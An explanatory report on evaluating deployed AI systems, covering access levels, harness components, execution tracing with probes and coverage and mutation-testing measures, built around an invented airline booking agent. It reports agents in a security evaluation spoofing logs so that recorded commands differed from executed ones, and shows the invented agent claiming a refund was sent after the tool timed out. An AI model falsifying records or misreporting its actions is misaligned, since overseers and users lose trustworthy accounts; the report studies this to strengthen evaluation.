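# Ground truth and coverage in evaluating deployed AI systems with and without access to internals

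## The parts of a deployed AI system and what an evaluator can see

A deployed AI system is an artificial intelligence product as people use it, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that books travel. It is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Users reach the model only through the code, written instructions (prompts), tools, stored data and checks that surround it. Evaluating the system means running it on chosen inputs and judging what it does. Some evaluators work for the company that built the system and can read all of its code. Others, including customers, journalists and often regulators, can only enter text and read the output.

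People who rely on an evaluation usually want to know how much of the system the tests reached and whether it behaved correctly there. Coverage is the share of listed parts or behaviours that the tests exercised. Ground truth is a trusted record that an evaluator can use to check claims about the system. Having the source code makes both easier to get but doesn't guarantee either.

### What surrounds the model

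The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. It lists the usual additions as retrieval, which looks up documents for the model to draw on, filters on inputs and outputs, tools, and, in more elaborate products, several agents working together. The code that connects these parts is the harness, which builds the model's prompts, reads its outputs and runs the tools. A model cannot issue a refund or delete a file by itself. It outputs a tool request as text, and the harness runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind.

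*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight functions and illustrates them with a browser-based research agent. Orchestration determines how the agent splits up its task and when it stops. Context and memory hold the question, the retrieved pages and the working notes. Tool interfaces let the agent search, open pages and extract text. Operational knowledge consists of standing instructions, for instance to prefer primary sources. A sandbox limits which sites and folders the agent can reach. Permissions determine what it may do within those limits without asking. For example, it can read a page automatically but needs the user's approval to submit a form. Verification checks the output and keeps logs, and the runtime handles retries, time limits and saved progress.

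Some of these functions, such as sandboxing and permissions, are hard to tell apart until one fails. An agent with overly loose permissions can destroy files in its own workspace even if the sandbox is intact, and strict permissions do not contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. An evaluator who records only that the product has "a security layer" cannot tell which of these failures the product is vulnerable to.

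The harness can be a very large program. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-source agents with codebases of about 12,700 to 851,000 lines. The harness also changes results a good deal. Gertler and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Mobile, a benchmark of mobile-app programming, on which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The comparison did not equalise the computing power used, so the sixfold gap is not a clean measure of harness quality, but it is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a property of the model alone.

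A fault can also lie entirely outside the model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to give shorter answers, added to the system prompt (the standing text sent to the model with every request). Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no change.

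To measure coverage, evaluators must decide what counts as one part. Gertler and colleagues' eight functions are too coarse for this, since "tool interfaces" may include three tools or sixty. A component here means a part that an evaluator can name and count, such as a single tool, check, prompt or sub-agent (a helper agent to which the main one hands part of a task). Components are also active at different times. In the harness that *Harness^2* (2026) describes, the system prompt, guardrails and long-term memory reach the model on every call. Skills (written procedures for special jobs) and sub-agents are used only when the model invokes them. Plugins run around the tool calls regardless of what the model chooses, so they enforce behaviour that the model could ignore if it were only a prompt instruction. Thousands of tests may therefore never activate a sub-agent for a rare kind of request,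 even though every test activates the system prompt.

### Kinds of access

In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator chooses inputs, sends them and examines the visible outputs. The evaluator can repeat an input, vary it, hold a long conversation and time the replies. This produces a conversation trace, which records only the visible turns. If a reply quotes today's fares, the evaluator can only infer that a tool probably fetched them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of access hides which subsystems a product contains, so an auditor cannot, for example, study an output filter separately from the model behind it. Xiong and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks work this way, scoring whether the agent finished the task and treating everything inside as opaque.

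Grey-box evaluation adds a partial record of execution. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses light instrumentation to record the sequence of tools an agent invokes on each input, then uses that sequence to decide which inputs to try next. Software testing usually tracks which branches of code a run takes. *VeriGrey* tracks tool calls instead, because an agent can run the same code when it reads a file as when it overwrites one, and the difference lies in which tool the model picked.

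The kind of white-box evaluation that matters most for coverage starts from the system's source code. The evaluator can read the code, list its components, run one component alone, and insert probes, which are small additions that record when a component runs. The probes produce an execution trace that includes internal events as well as the visible turns.

In much of the literature on AI audits, "white-box" has a different meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which measure how small changes would alter its output), along with the ability to train it further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a similar definition. Both works put source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and training details.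 To avoid confusion, in what follows "white-box" always refers to source code access, and "model-internals access" refers to access to weights and activations.

Access to a system's harness and access to its model's weights can be separate. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. Anyone who downloaded the files could study how the product assembled its prompts and ran its tools, but not the computation inside Claude. When a company builds a closed product on a model whose weights are public, outsiders can study the model but not the harness.

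An evaluator may also have access to documents and development records, such as design papers, training details, internal test reports and the history of changes to the code. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about a model separately from access to it, and grades the information by depth. The deployment information a company could share ranges from the system prompt and a description of what the model is able and permitted to do, at the least, to the architecture of the code around the model, at the most. Evaluators can use documents and records to learn why a component exists and what its developers already knew about its faults, but these materials go out of date. Gertler and colleagues point out that a release document is out of date as soon as someone changes a tool list or a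 permission rule on its own. They propose that developers also record the configuration at the start and end of each run, along with any material change in between.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator sees | What stays out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Choose, repeat and vary inputs | Replies, other visible outputs, timing | Which components exist and which ran |
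| Grey-box | The same | Also part of the execution, such as the tool calls | Whatever the partial record omits |
| White-box (source code) | Read and change the code, insert probes, run parts alone | The components in the code and, with probes, those that ran | Computation inside the model; settings held on other servers |
| Model-internals | Inspect weights and activations, train the model further | The model's numerical state | The harness |
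| Documents and development records | Read designs, test reports and change histories | What the developers intended and already knew | Whether the running system matches the papers |

Other papers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "white-box" only for an investigator who has the weights and training data, and "grey-box" for one who has the logs, prompts and tool-call traces without them. Charnock and colleagues' grey-box evaluator sees limited model internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, but not logs or tool calls as such. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) describes its target as a black box but records the agent's commands, tool calls and file operations, which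 makes it a grey-box evaluation by the definitions above. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) puts weights, training procedure and source code in one "white-box" category. The label on a published evaluation is therefore a poor guide to what the evaluators had access to, and a reader has to look for the list.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also show how differences in access affect an investigation. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and may find that someone planted a false entry in the documents. Only the model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful replies has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence.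 Real access is often patchier than this, and an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs.

### What exists, what ran and what was right

"Ground truth" covers what exists in the system, what ran, and what was right, and an evaluator needs something different to establish each. Establishing what exists requires an inventory, which is a full list of the system's components or of the behaviours it should support. Establishing what ran requires an execution record. Establishing what was right requires an oracle, which is whatever the evaluator uses to decide if a run was correct, such as a reference answer, a comparison with the final state of a database, a person, or another model acting as judge. Singapore AISI distinguishes two forms of reference for judging correctness, an expected answer to compare with and a set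 of criteria, such as a rule that an email must contain no personal addresses.

An evaluator in a research setting can have all of these at once. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) pairs a tester that sees only conversations with a "privileged auditor", also a language model, that has the agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls, plus an inventory of documented behaviours. Outside such experiments, an evaluator often has only some of the three.

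From the leaked Claude Code files, a reader could list components but could not conclude which ones ran for users. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the files contained dozens of feature flags, which are switches in the code, for capabilities that looked finished but had not shipped. One was an assistant that kept working in the background while the user was idle. Cen and Alur make the point more generally about what they call the model skeleton, a description of a system's components and their connections without the trained weights. An auditor can learn from it how many parts there are and how they fit together, but systems with identical skeletons can behave very differently.

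Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI, was the opposite case in July 2026. A researcher captured its network traffic before the source code was public. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* recounts that the tool uploaded the entire code repository even though the prompt was "reply OK, do not read any files". In a test on a 12 GB repository of files that the agent never read, the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB while the channel to the model carried 192 KB. Nothing in the replies indicated the upload. The traffic was good evidence that an upload component existed and had run, but it could not show what else the program contained. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the company promised to delete the data.

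The uploads then stopped without an update to the program. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the same version, 0.2.93, made no storage requests in six new tests, and that the company's server now returned a setting that disabled them. Someone with the installed program's complete code could have found the upload function but not known whether it was active on a given day. SpaceXAI published the code soon afterwards. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled, and only one entry in the change history, so outsiders could read the source code but not see how it had developed.

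An evaluator can also know that a component exists and runs, but lack a good enough oracle. Anthropic's new line about shorter answers, for example, went out with every request, and the company's evaluations showed no decline over several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line. A benchmark with reference answers has the opposite gap, since it can establish that the agent got the task right without showing which components produced the result.

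A log is ground truth only if nothing has tampered with it. Gertler and colleagues describe an investigation of OpenAI agents that, during a security evaluation in July 2026, shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the executed ones. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore want run records kept where the agent cannot write and compared with independent observations of the system.

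### An invented example: the airline agent

Later sections use an airline booking agent as a worked example. The agent and its numbers are invented. It has 20 components: 10 tools, 6 checks and 4 prompts. The tools handle tasks such as searching for flights, changing a seat or issuing a refund. Each check runs only under certain conditions; one, for example, examines refunds above a set amount. The harness picks prompts to suit the request. Two of the tools are behind a switch that is off in production, so customers never reach them.

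The airline's engineers have the source code and have inserted probes. They run their test suite with the switch in its production position, and the probes show that the suite activates 8 tools, 3 checks and 3 prompts. An outside tester, who has only the chat window, can identify 11 components from the replies but does not know that there are 20.

Suppose a passenger asks to cancel a flight, and the agent replies that the booking is cancelled and the money is on its way. An outside tester sees only that reply, which would read the same if the refund tool had failed or never run. An evaluator with grey-box access to the tool calls sees the harness look up the booking, cancel it and issue the refund. The engineers can also see which prompt was in use and whether the check on large refunds ran. Whether the passenger was owed the money depends on the fare rules, which the trace doesn't show.

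## Recording which components run

The airline engineers' count of 14 activated components out of 20 is only as reliable as the probes that produced it. If an engineer puts a probe in the wrong place, loses its output or matches it to the wrong component, the count will be wrong even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

### From a probe to a count

The engineers first choose which events to record. "The refund tool ran" can mean that the harness offered the tool to the model, that the model requested it, that the harness started it, or that it finished. Recording the start is enough to count the tool as activated. Recording the end shows whether it worked, and recording which tools were offered helps explain why one was not used. Similarly, the check on large refunds may approve a refund, block it, or not run because the refund was small. If its probe fires only when the check blocks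 a refund, the engineers cannot tell whether the check approved a refund or never ran.

They then place the probes. In many harnesses, every tool call passes through one piece of code. Xiong and colleagues give a sample program that loops over the tool requests in the model's reply, looks up each name in a table of tools, decodes the arguments and calls the matching function. A single probe around that last step records calls to any tool in the table.

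The pseudocode below wraps the step for the airline agent. Its field names come from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one operation, with a start, an end and some labelled details, and a trace is a set of linked spans.

```
function run_tool(call, parent):
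    span = start_span("execute_tool " + call.name, parent)
    span["gen_ai.operation.name"] = "execute_tool"
    span["gen_ai.tool.name"]      = call.name
    span["gen_ai.tool.call.id"]   = call.id
    try:
        return TOOLS[call.name](call.arguments)
    on error e:
        span["error.type"] = name_of(e)
        raise e
    finally:
        end_span(span)
```

The wrapper opens a span before the tool starts and closes it when the tool ends, whether the tool succeeds or fails. It passes the result or the error on unchanged, so the rest of the harness should work as it did before. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the lookup fails inside the wrapper and leaves a span with an error, so the engineers cannot count every span as an activated component.

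Each span also needs an identifier for its run, which `start_span` copies from the parent. This is easy inside one program, but if the refund tool runs on another server, the harness has to send the identifier with the request, and the server has to attach it to its own spans. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) reports that with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers, the agent and the server often produced separate, unlinked traces. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39. When both sides pass on the same identifier, the server's span appears underneath the agent's. A conversation may contain several runs, so it needs its own identifier too. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires one on every span in a conversation.

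The probes send their spans to a collector, a separate program that stores them, preferably somewhere the agent cannot write. Suppose a passenger cancels a booking and the refund tool gets no answer from the payment service. With similar wrappers around the prompts, checks and model calls, the trace might look like this:

```
build 4.2.0    conversation c-118    trace 7f3a

start     duration
invoke_agent booking_agent             0 ms     9,240 ms
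  select_prompt cancellations          2 ms         1 ms
  chat                                 5 ms     1,105 ms
  execute_tool find_booking        1,112 ms       148 ms
  chat                             1,262 ms     1,038 ms
  execute_tool cancel_booking      2,302 ms       388 ms
  chat                             2,692 ms       968 ms
  run_check large_refund           3,662 ms         3 ms
  execute_tool issue_refund        3,667 ms     5,001 ms   error.type = timeout
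  chat                             8,670 ms       565 ms
```

"Chat" is OpenTelemetry's name for a model call. In the last one, the model wrote that the money was on its way. The trace contradicts that reply, or at least doesn't support it. But the trace doesn't show whether the passenger got the money, because a timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting, and the payment may have gone through afterwards.

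Finally, the engineers match the spans to the inventory. Five of these ten spans correspond to components (one prompt, three tools and one check), and the other five are the four model calls and the run as a whole. The names must match exactly. Gao (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, gives the example of a skill called "pdf", which loose matching would credit with the activity of another called "pdf-backup". Gao also separates the claim that an event happened from the claim that it belongs to a particular component. A log may show directly that an agent read a file, but whether it did so as part of a particular skill has to be inferred, and the inference is weak if it rests only on the two events being close in time.

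A span without an inventory entry usually means the inventory is incomplete. It is harder to interpret a listed component that has no span, because the component may never have run or its probe may be broken. Six of the airline's components have no spans across the whole suite: two tools, three checks and a prompt. The engineers can run each one alone and see whether a span appears. If it does, the probe works and the suite missed that component.

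### Where the probes can sit

A tool wrapper is one of several options. Xiong and colleagues used standard coverage packages for Python and TypeScript, which automatically record every line and branch that runs. These packages don't record what the code is for. In the sample program above, the first successful call to any tool marks every line of the loop as executed, so an evaluator has to look inside each tool's own function to tell the tools apart. The packages also miss prompts stored in text files, which contain no code to mark. Zhang and colleagues chose tool calls over branches for a similar reason.

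Developers build many agents on frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop between model and tools. Some frameworks produce traces themselves, and the OpenTelemetry conventions are meant to make these traces consistent. According to Greptime, the working group behind the conventions formed in April 2024 to standardise the records of model calls and later took on agents, tools and MCP. Version 1.41 distinguishes calls to remote agents from calls to agents running in the same program, and requires each tool's span name to include the tool's name. In May 2026 the conventions still had "Development" status, so field names could change, and there was no public date for a stable version. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*.

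The conventions have a large gap for measuring coverage, because the standard operation names include calling a model, invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents, but not running a check or choosing a prompt. Developers can add their own names, as the airline's engineers did with `run_check` and `select_prompt`. Without those two names, half of the airline's inventory would be missing from the trace. The text of the system prompt could show which prompt was in use, but OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default because it is often long and may be sensitive. OpenTelemetry also tells developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that automatic tracing misses.

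Someone also has to write the tracing code for each framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work as finding suitable places to attach probes, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. This takes enough engineering time that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it. A program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions, and engineers review the agents' plan and code.

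Probes can also sit outside the agent, for example in a gateway, a server through which the agent sends its model and tool calls. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway product that logs each call and whether it completed, failed or broke a policy. The only change the agent needs is a new address for its calls. However, the gateway does not record tools that the agent runs locally.

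The operating system is another place to record which components run. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation in October. eBPF lets small programs run inside the Linux kernel, where they can observe the requests that an application sends and receives. The instrumentation requires no change to the application's source code. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends automatic methods for quick first deployments and for third-party software that users cannot modify. Probes in the operating system can reveal activity that the harness's own logs omit. The network capture that exposed Grok Build's uploads also observed the program from outside.

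Each kind of probe would give the engineers a different account of the failed refund:

| Where the probe sits | What it records of the failed refund | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines and branches | The refund function's lines and the error handling ran | Which prompt text was in use; code on other servers |
| Tool calls | The tool's name, its duration and the timeout | Checks, prompts and tools called by another route |
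| Framework tracing | The same, with the model calls before and after | Checks and prompts, unless the developers add spans for them |
| Gateway | The model calls, and the refund call if it takes that route | Work done inside the harness |
| Operating system | A request to the payment service that got no answer | Which component sent it, and why |

Engineers often combine these methods, and mismatches between the records can be useful. For example, a request to the payment service with no matching tool span suggests that some part of the program issues refunds without going through the wrapper.

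### Three coding agents and 126 runs

Gao's study shows how much can go wrong when an evaluator has to rely on the events an agent already produces. The study examines skills, which are written procedures that a model can call on and that may include scripts and other files. The model first sees a short description of each skill and gets the full instructions later, so a skill can be available but never chosen, or chosen without its instructions loading. Gao divides a skill's use into eight stages, from the user's request through loading and execution to the outcome.

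Gao's software reads the agents' transcripts, the events they pass to outside programs, and signals from the file system, without adding anything to the agents' code. An adapter for each agent translates these into a common format. The study covered three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Qoder. Each ran once under each of seven conditions on a small set of files from each of six software repositories, for a total of 126 runs. One condition was clean, four had a planted fault (failed instructions, a missing resource, a failed command or a corrupted output file), and two had absent or contradictory evidence about the outcome. A script wrote a reference record of each run, so Gao knew what had happened without relying on the agents' logs.

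| Agent | Runs where the adapter found the skill in use | Runs with a planted fault that had a failure-like event | Clean runs that had a failure-like event | Planted faults located at the right stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |

Codex returned the correct reference record in all 42 of its runs, so it was clearly doing the work. But an evaluator who counted activated components from Codex's reconstructed record would have concluded that the skill never ran. With OpenCode, the evaluator would have counted activations correctly but missed every planted fault.

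Qoder's record is the most misleading. Every run, with or without a planted fault, contained an event that suggested failure, so these events could not be used to tell whether anything had gone wrong. Looking only at the runs with faults would make detection seem successful. The adapter found the right stage for only six of the 24 faults. Gao summarizes this as "event presence is not boundary fidelity", meaning that an event in the record does not establish the stage at which a run first went wrong.

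The faults were artificial and each combination ran only once, so the study provides little evidence about how often real agents fail. It also doesn't rank the three products, because its numbers describe particular adapters reading particular versions. But most of the counts are either zero or the maximum, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between agents.

Organising the same events better helped to some extent. Gao gave the records to a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and asked it where each run had failed. When given a minimally structured list of events, the model reported a failure in all 18 clean runs. When Gao's software had sorted the events by stage and labelled the strength of the evidence, the model reported no failures in the clean runs, and it named the correct stage in 108 of 126 cases, up from 72. But the records it cited supported its answer in only 46 cases,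 so an engineer who wants to know why a run failed would have to check the cited events.

### Missing and misleading events

A failure can be absent from a trace even when the probe works as intended. The airline's wrapper records an error only if the tool raises one. If the payment service returns "refund declined" and the tool passes that on as ordinary text, the span looks the same as one for a successful refund. OpenTelemetry requires an error label only when the operation ended in an error, and it lets developers decide whether to record tool arguments and results because they may contain sensitive data. With the default settings, the word "declined" would appear nowhere in the trace. The engineers have to decide what counts as failure for each tool and make the wrapper test for it. Gao found the same problem in a separate set of 60 calls. An external program confirmed every success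 and every failure, yet none of the matched sessions contained an explicit failure event.

Events can also be lost after the probe has fired. If a harness crashes before it sends its spans, those spans are lost, including any that might explain the crash. More often, engineers discard data on purpose. Snowflake, which sells a product for storing such data, points out that agent traces are longer and contain more spans than ordinary application traces, and that teams often keep only a sample to save money.

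Sampling hardly affects an estimate of how long a typical call takes, but it can miss a rare component completely. If the airline keeps a random 1% of its production conversations, and one of the checks ran in 30 conversations last month, the chance that none of the 30 is in the sample is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the sampling decision is made at the start of a span, it can depend on the fact that a tool is about to run but not on whether the tool will fail. The engineers can turn sampling off for their test suite. In production they can keep a counter for each component, which takes almost no storage and includes every activation but doesn't record what else happened in the run.

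The content of a trace may also differ from what the model received. OpenTelemetry lets developers attach a function that edits prompts and replies before they are recorded, for instance to remove names, and recommends storing the edited version in the trace. This protects passengers' privacy, but it can also remove the detail that explains a failure, such as an instruction hidden in a passenger's message.

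The probes can also affect the agent. In Gao's tests on one Linux machine, recording an event raised the 95th-percentile time of a call by 0.7 or 1.3 milliseconds, depending on how the collector received it. On a second Linux system, the larger increase was about 2.4 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with a model call of a second or so, but they could matter in a harness that runs several tools at once, where a few milliseconds can change which one finishes first. Printed output is a bigger risk for coding agents, which read what appears in the terminal. If a probe prints a message there, the text enters the model's next prompt, and the model may respond to it. Gao checked for this, and the collector printed nothing in any of the Linux tests. Engineers should also make sure that an error in a probe cannot stop the tool it is monitoring.

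### The tested build and the deployed one

Engineers often put their most detailed probes in a test build that customers don't use. Even OpenTelemetry's advice leads to different settings, since it suggests storing prompts and replies directly in the trace before release, but in separate storage with its own access controls in production. That difference is probably harmless, but a difference in which components are switched on is not. If the airline's engineers had left the switch for unreleased tools on during testing, their suite might have activated all 10 tools, and the count would have risen from 14 to 16 even though the product that passengers use was tested no better.

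A version number helps connect a trace to a build, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for it. The trace also needs to identify the settings, because they can change a system's behavior without changing its version, as when a server setting stopped Grok Build's uploads.

One method is to use a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the contents of files that changes if the files do. Gao used fingerprints to tie the study's reports to the exact test files and scripts used. The airline could calculate one from the code before it adds the probes, together with the prompts, tool list and switch positions, and compare it with the fingerprint of the deployed build. Matching fingerprints would show that both builds started from the same files. They would not cover live data or settings held by another company, or show whether the probes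 had changed the agent's behaviour. To check for changes in behaviour, the engineers could run the same conversations with and without probes and compare the bookings and refunds in the database rather than the wording of the replies, which varies between runs anyway.

The record can also go out of date. Gao treats each adapter as a measuring instrument that needs recalibrating for every version of the agent. A new version starts as unsupported, and the developers rerun the clean and faulty cases before anyone relies on its events. This is a lot of work for an agent that changes every few days, but the alternative is to assume that an event still means what it meant in the last version.

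Some components run on machines where the engineers cannot place probes. The airline's trace shows when each model call began and ended, but not what happened inside the provider's service. Even the model's identity can be uncertain. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that produced the response, because a general name may refer to any of several dated versions. It also warns that the recorded provider may not be the actual one, since different companies offer models through the same kind of interface and some pass requests on to others.

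Providers have begun to share more of this information. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October 2026 Anthropic started a public beta that lets developers export traces from its model interface and the agents it hosts. A company whose agent runs on Anthropic's servers can now get an execution trace without building its own tracing. It still cannot add a probe there, so it cannot record events that the export leaves out.

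## Measuring coverage with the source code

Once the airline's engineers trust their execution records, they can calculate coverage with a simple division, but the same tests can score 50%, 78% or 100% depending on what the engineers put on the list.

### Lines, branches, paths and mutants

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that at least one test ran. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produced. An `if` statement has two outcomes, so to cover both, the tests have to make its condition true at least once and false at least once. Tool coverage is the share of an agent's tools that it called during the tests.

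Suppose the airline's harness handles refunds with the code below, and the check stops the function if it finds a problem.

```
function refund(booking, amount):
    if amount > 500:
        large_refund_check(booking, amount)
    issue_refund(booking, amount)
```

A test with an $800 refund runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because no test has skipped the check. A second test with a $100 refund raises branch coverage to 100%.

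Path coverage counts complete routes through a program. This function has two, but the number doubles with every independent decision, and 20 decisions in a row give more than a million paths. For an agent, a path usually means the sequence of tools it calls. The eight tools that airline passengers can reach allow 37,448 sequences of up to five calls. Most of these sequences make no sense, such as those that issue a refund before finding the booking. The engineers would have to decide which ones are possible before they could calculate a coverage percentage.

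All of these measures record whether something ran, not whether a test would have detected a mistake. As *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out, a suite with no oracles can reach 100% code coverage. Mutation testing checks whether the tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant.

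```
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program on every input, so no test can kill it. No general method can find all equivalent mutants, and researchers often divide the number of killed mutants by the total number of mutants, which makes the score slightly too low.

Suppose the engineers' two refund tests look only at whether the payment went out, and the check approves the $800 refund. Four possible mutants of the function show what those tests miss:

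| Change to the code | Tests look only for the payment | Tests also look for the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `500` becomes `5000` | Survives | Killed |
| The line with the check disappears | Survives | Killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Survives | Survives |
| The line with the payment disappears | Killed | Killed |

The first version of the tests has a mutation score of 25% and the second has 75%, although line and branch coverage are 100% for both. The engineers need to test a refund of exactly $500 to kill the remaining mutant.

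### What goes on the list

The airline's suite activated 14 of the agent's 20 components, or 70%. The engineers could reasonably leave out the two tools behind the switch, which no passenger can reach, and report 14 of 18, or 78%. That figure describes the product passengers use today, but 70% becomes the relevant figure once the airline plans to turn the switch on.

| List | Ran | Listed | Coverage |
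| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All components in the code | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| Components that passengers can reach | 14 | 18 | 78% |
| All tools | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Tools that passengers can reach | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Prompts | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Checks | 3 | 6 | 50% |

Coverage is lowest for the checks, which are meant to stop the agent from doing something expensive or forbidden. A reader who sees only "78% of reachable components" would not know that half of the checks never ran. Coverage may be even lower if the engineers count outcomes. Six checks that can each approve or block have 12 possible outcomes, and if the three that ran never blocked anything, the suite produced 3 of the 12, or 25%.

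The engineers can also change the headline figure by dividing the system differently. If they split each of the eight activated tools into two components, and the tests had already exercised both, coverage would rise from 70% to 79% (22 of 28) without any new tests. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of components, and comparing figures from two companies is risky unless they divided their systems in the same way.

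Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a standard set of measures for agents. It has five parts, each between 0 and 1:

| Part | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | Tools called ÷ tools available |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tools seen ÷ estimated number of feasible sequences |
| State | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct situations seen and λ is the number expected for this kind of agent |
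| Boundary | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ extreme values listed, such as a refund of zero |
| Model | Models tested ÷ models the agent should support |

Tool, boundary and model coverage are ordinary fractions. State coverage has no natural total because a conversation can develop in endless ways, so each new situation adds less to the score than the last, and the score never quite reaches 1. The score also depends heavily on λ. An agent that has been through 50 situations scores 63% if λ is 50 and 39% if λ is 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that setting λ well requires some testing first.

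Path coverage can fall when testing improves. The estimated total depends on how many paths have turned up only once or twice, so finding a new path may raise the estimate by more than one. If tests have found 10 of an estimated 14 paths, coverage is 71%. If a new test then finds an eleventh path and the estimate rises to about 17, coverage drops to 64%. The effect fades with more testing, but a team that rewards higher scores would have a reason not to run that test.

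Bhardwaj combines the five parts with a geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product:

```
overall = (tool × path × state × boundary × model)^(1/5)
```

The geometric mean penalises imbalance more than an ordinary average does. Four perfect scores and a zero would average 80%, but their geometric mean is zero. The overall figure can still hide less extreme gaps. If the five scores, in the order of the table, are 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 100%, the overall figure is 59%. Swapping the tool and boundary scores leaves it at 59%, even though the agent has now called three of its ten tools instead of eight. This matters because Bhardwaj also proposes that an agent that passes its tests can be released automatically if its overall coverage is above a minimum. None of the five parts counts checks or prompts directly, so the airline's three idle checks might not affect the score.

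Bhardwaj extends mutation testing in a similar way, from code to an agent's other parts. A mutant might have an instruction missing from its prompt, one tool fewer, a different model or a shortened conversation history. Because an agent's replies vary between runs, a single different reply doesn't show that the mutation had an effect. A test suite kills such a mutant only if the verdict over repeated runs changes, or if a statistical test finds a difference in the pass rate or the agent's behaviour. Agent mutation testing therefore takes much more computation than ordinary mutation testing, because every mutant needs many runs of the whole agent.

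### Harness code that depends on the model

Xiong and colleagues applied the conventional measures to the test suites of their ten open-source agents. They looked especially closely at the part of the harness that processes the model's output, because that code has to handle almost anything the model might produce.

To find this code, their analysis tool first marks every call to a model. It then follows the result through the program, into the variables that hold it, the functions that receive it and the decisions that depend on it. The tool counts any line whose value or execution depends on the model's output as model-dependent, and continues until it finds no more such lines. In the airline agent, these would include the line that reads a refund amount from the model's tool request and the check for whether that amount exceeds $500, but not the code that loads settings at start-up. Across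 the ten agents, model-dependent code made up an average of 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches.

The developers' tests ran an average of 44% of these lines and 41% of these branches, and their mutation score was 34%. For the whole codebases, the averages were 49% of lines and 37% of branches. The agents differed enormously:

| Agent | Model-dependent lines run | Model-dependent branches run | Mutation score |
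| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
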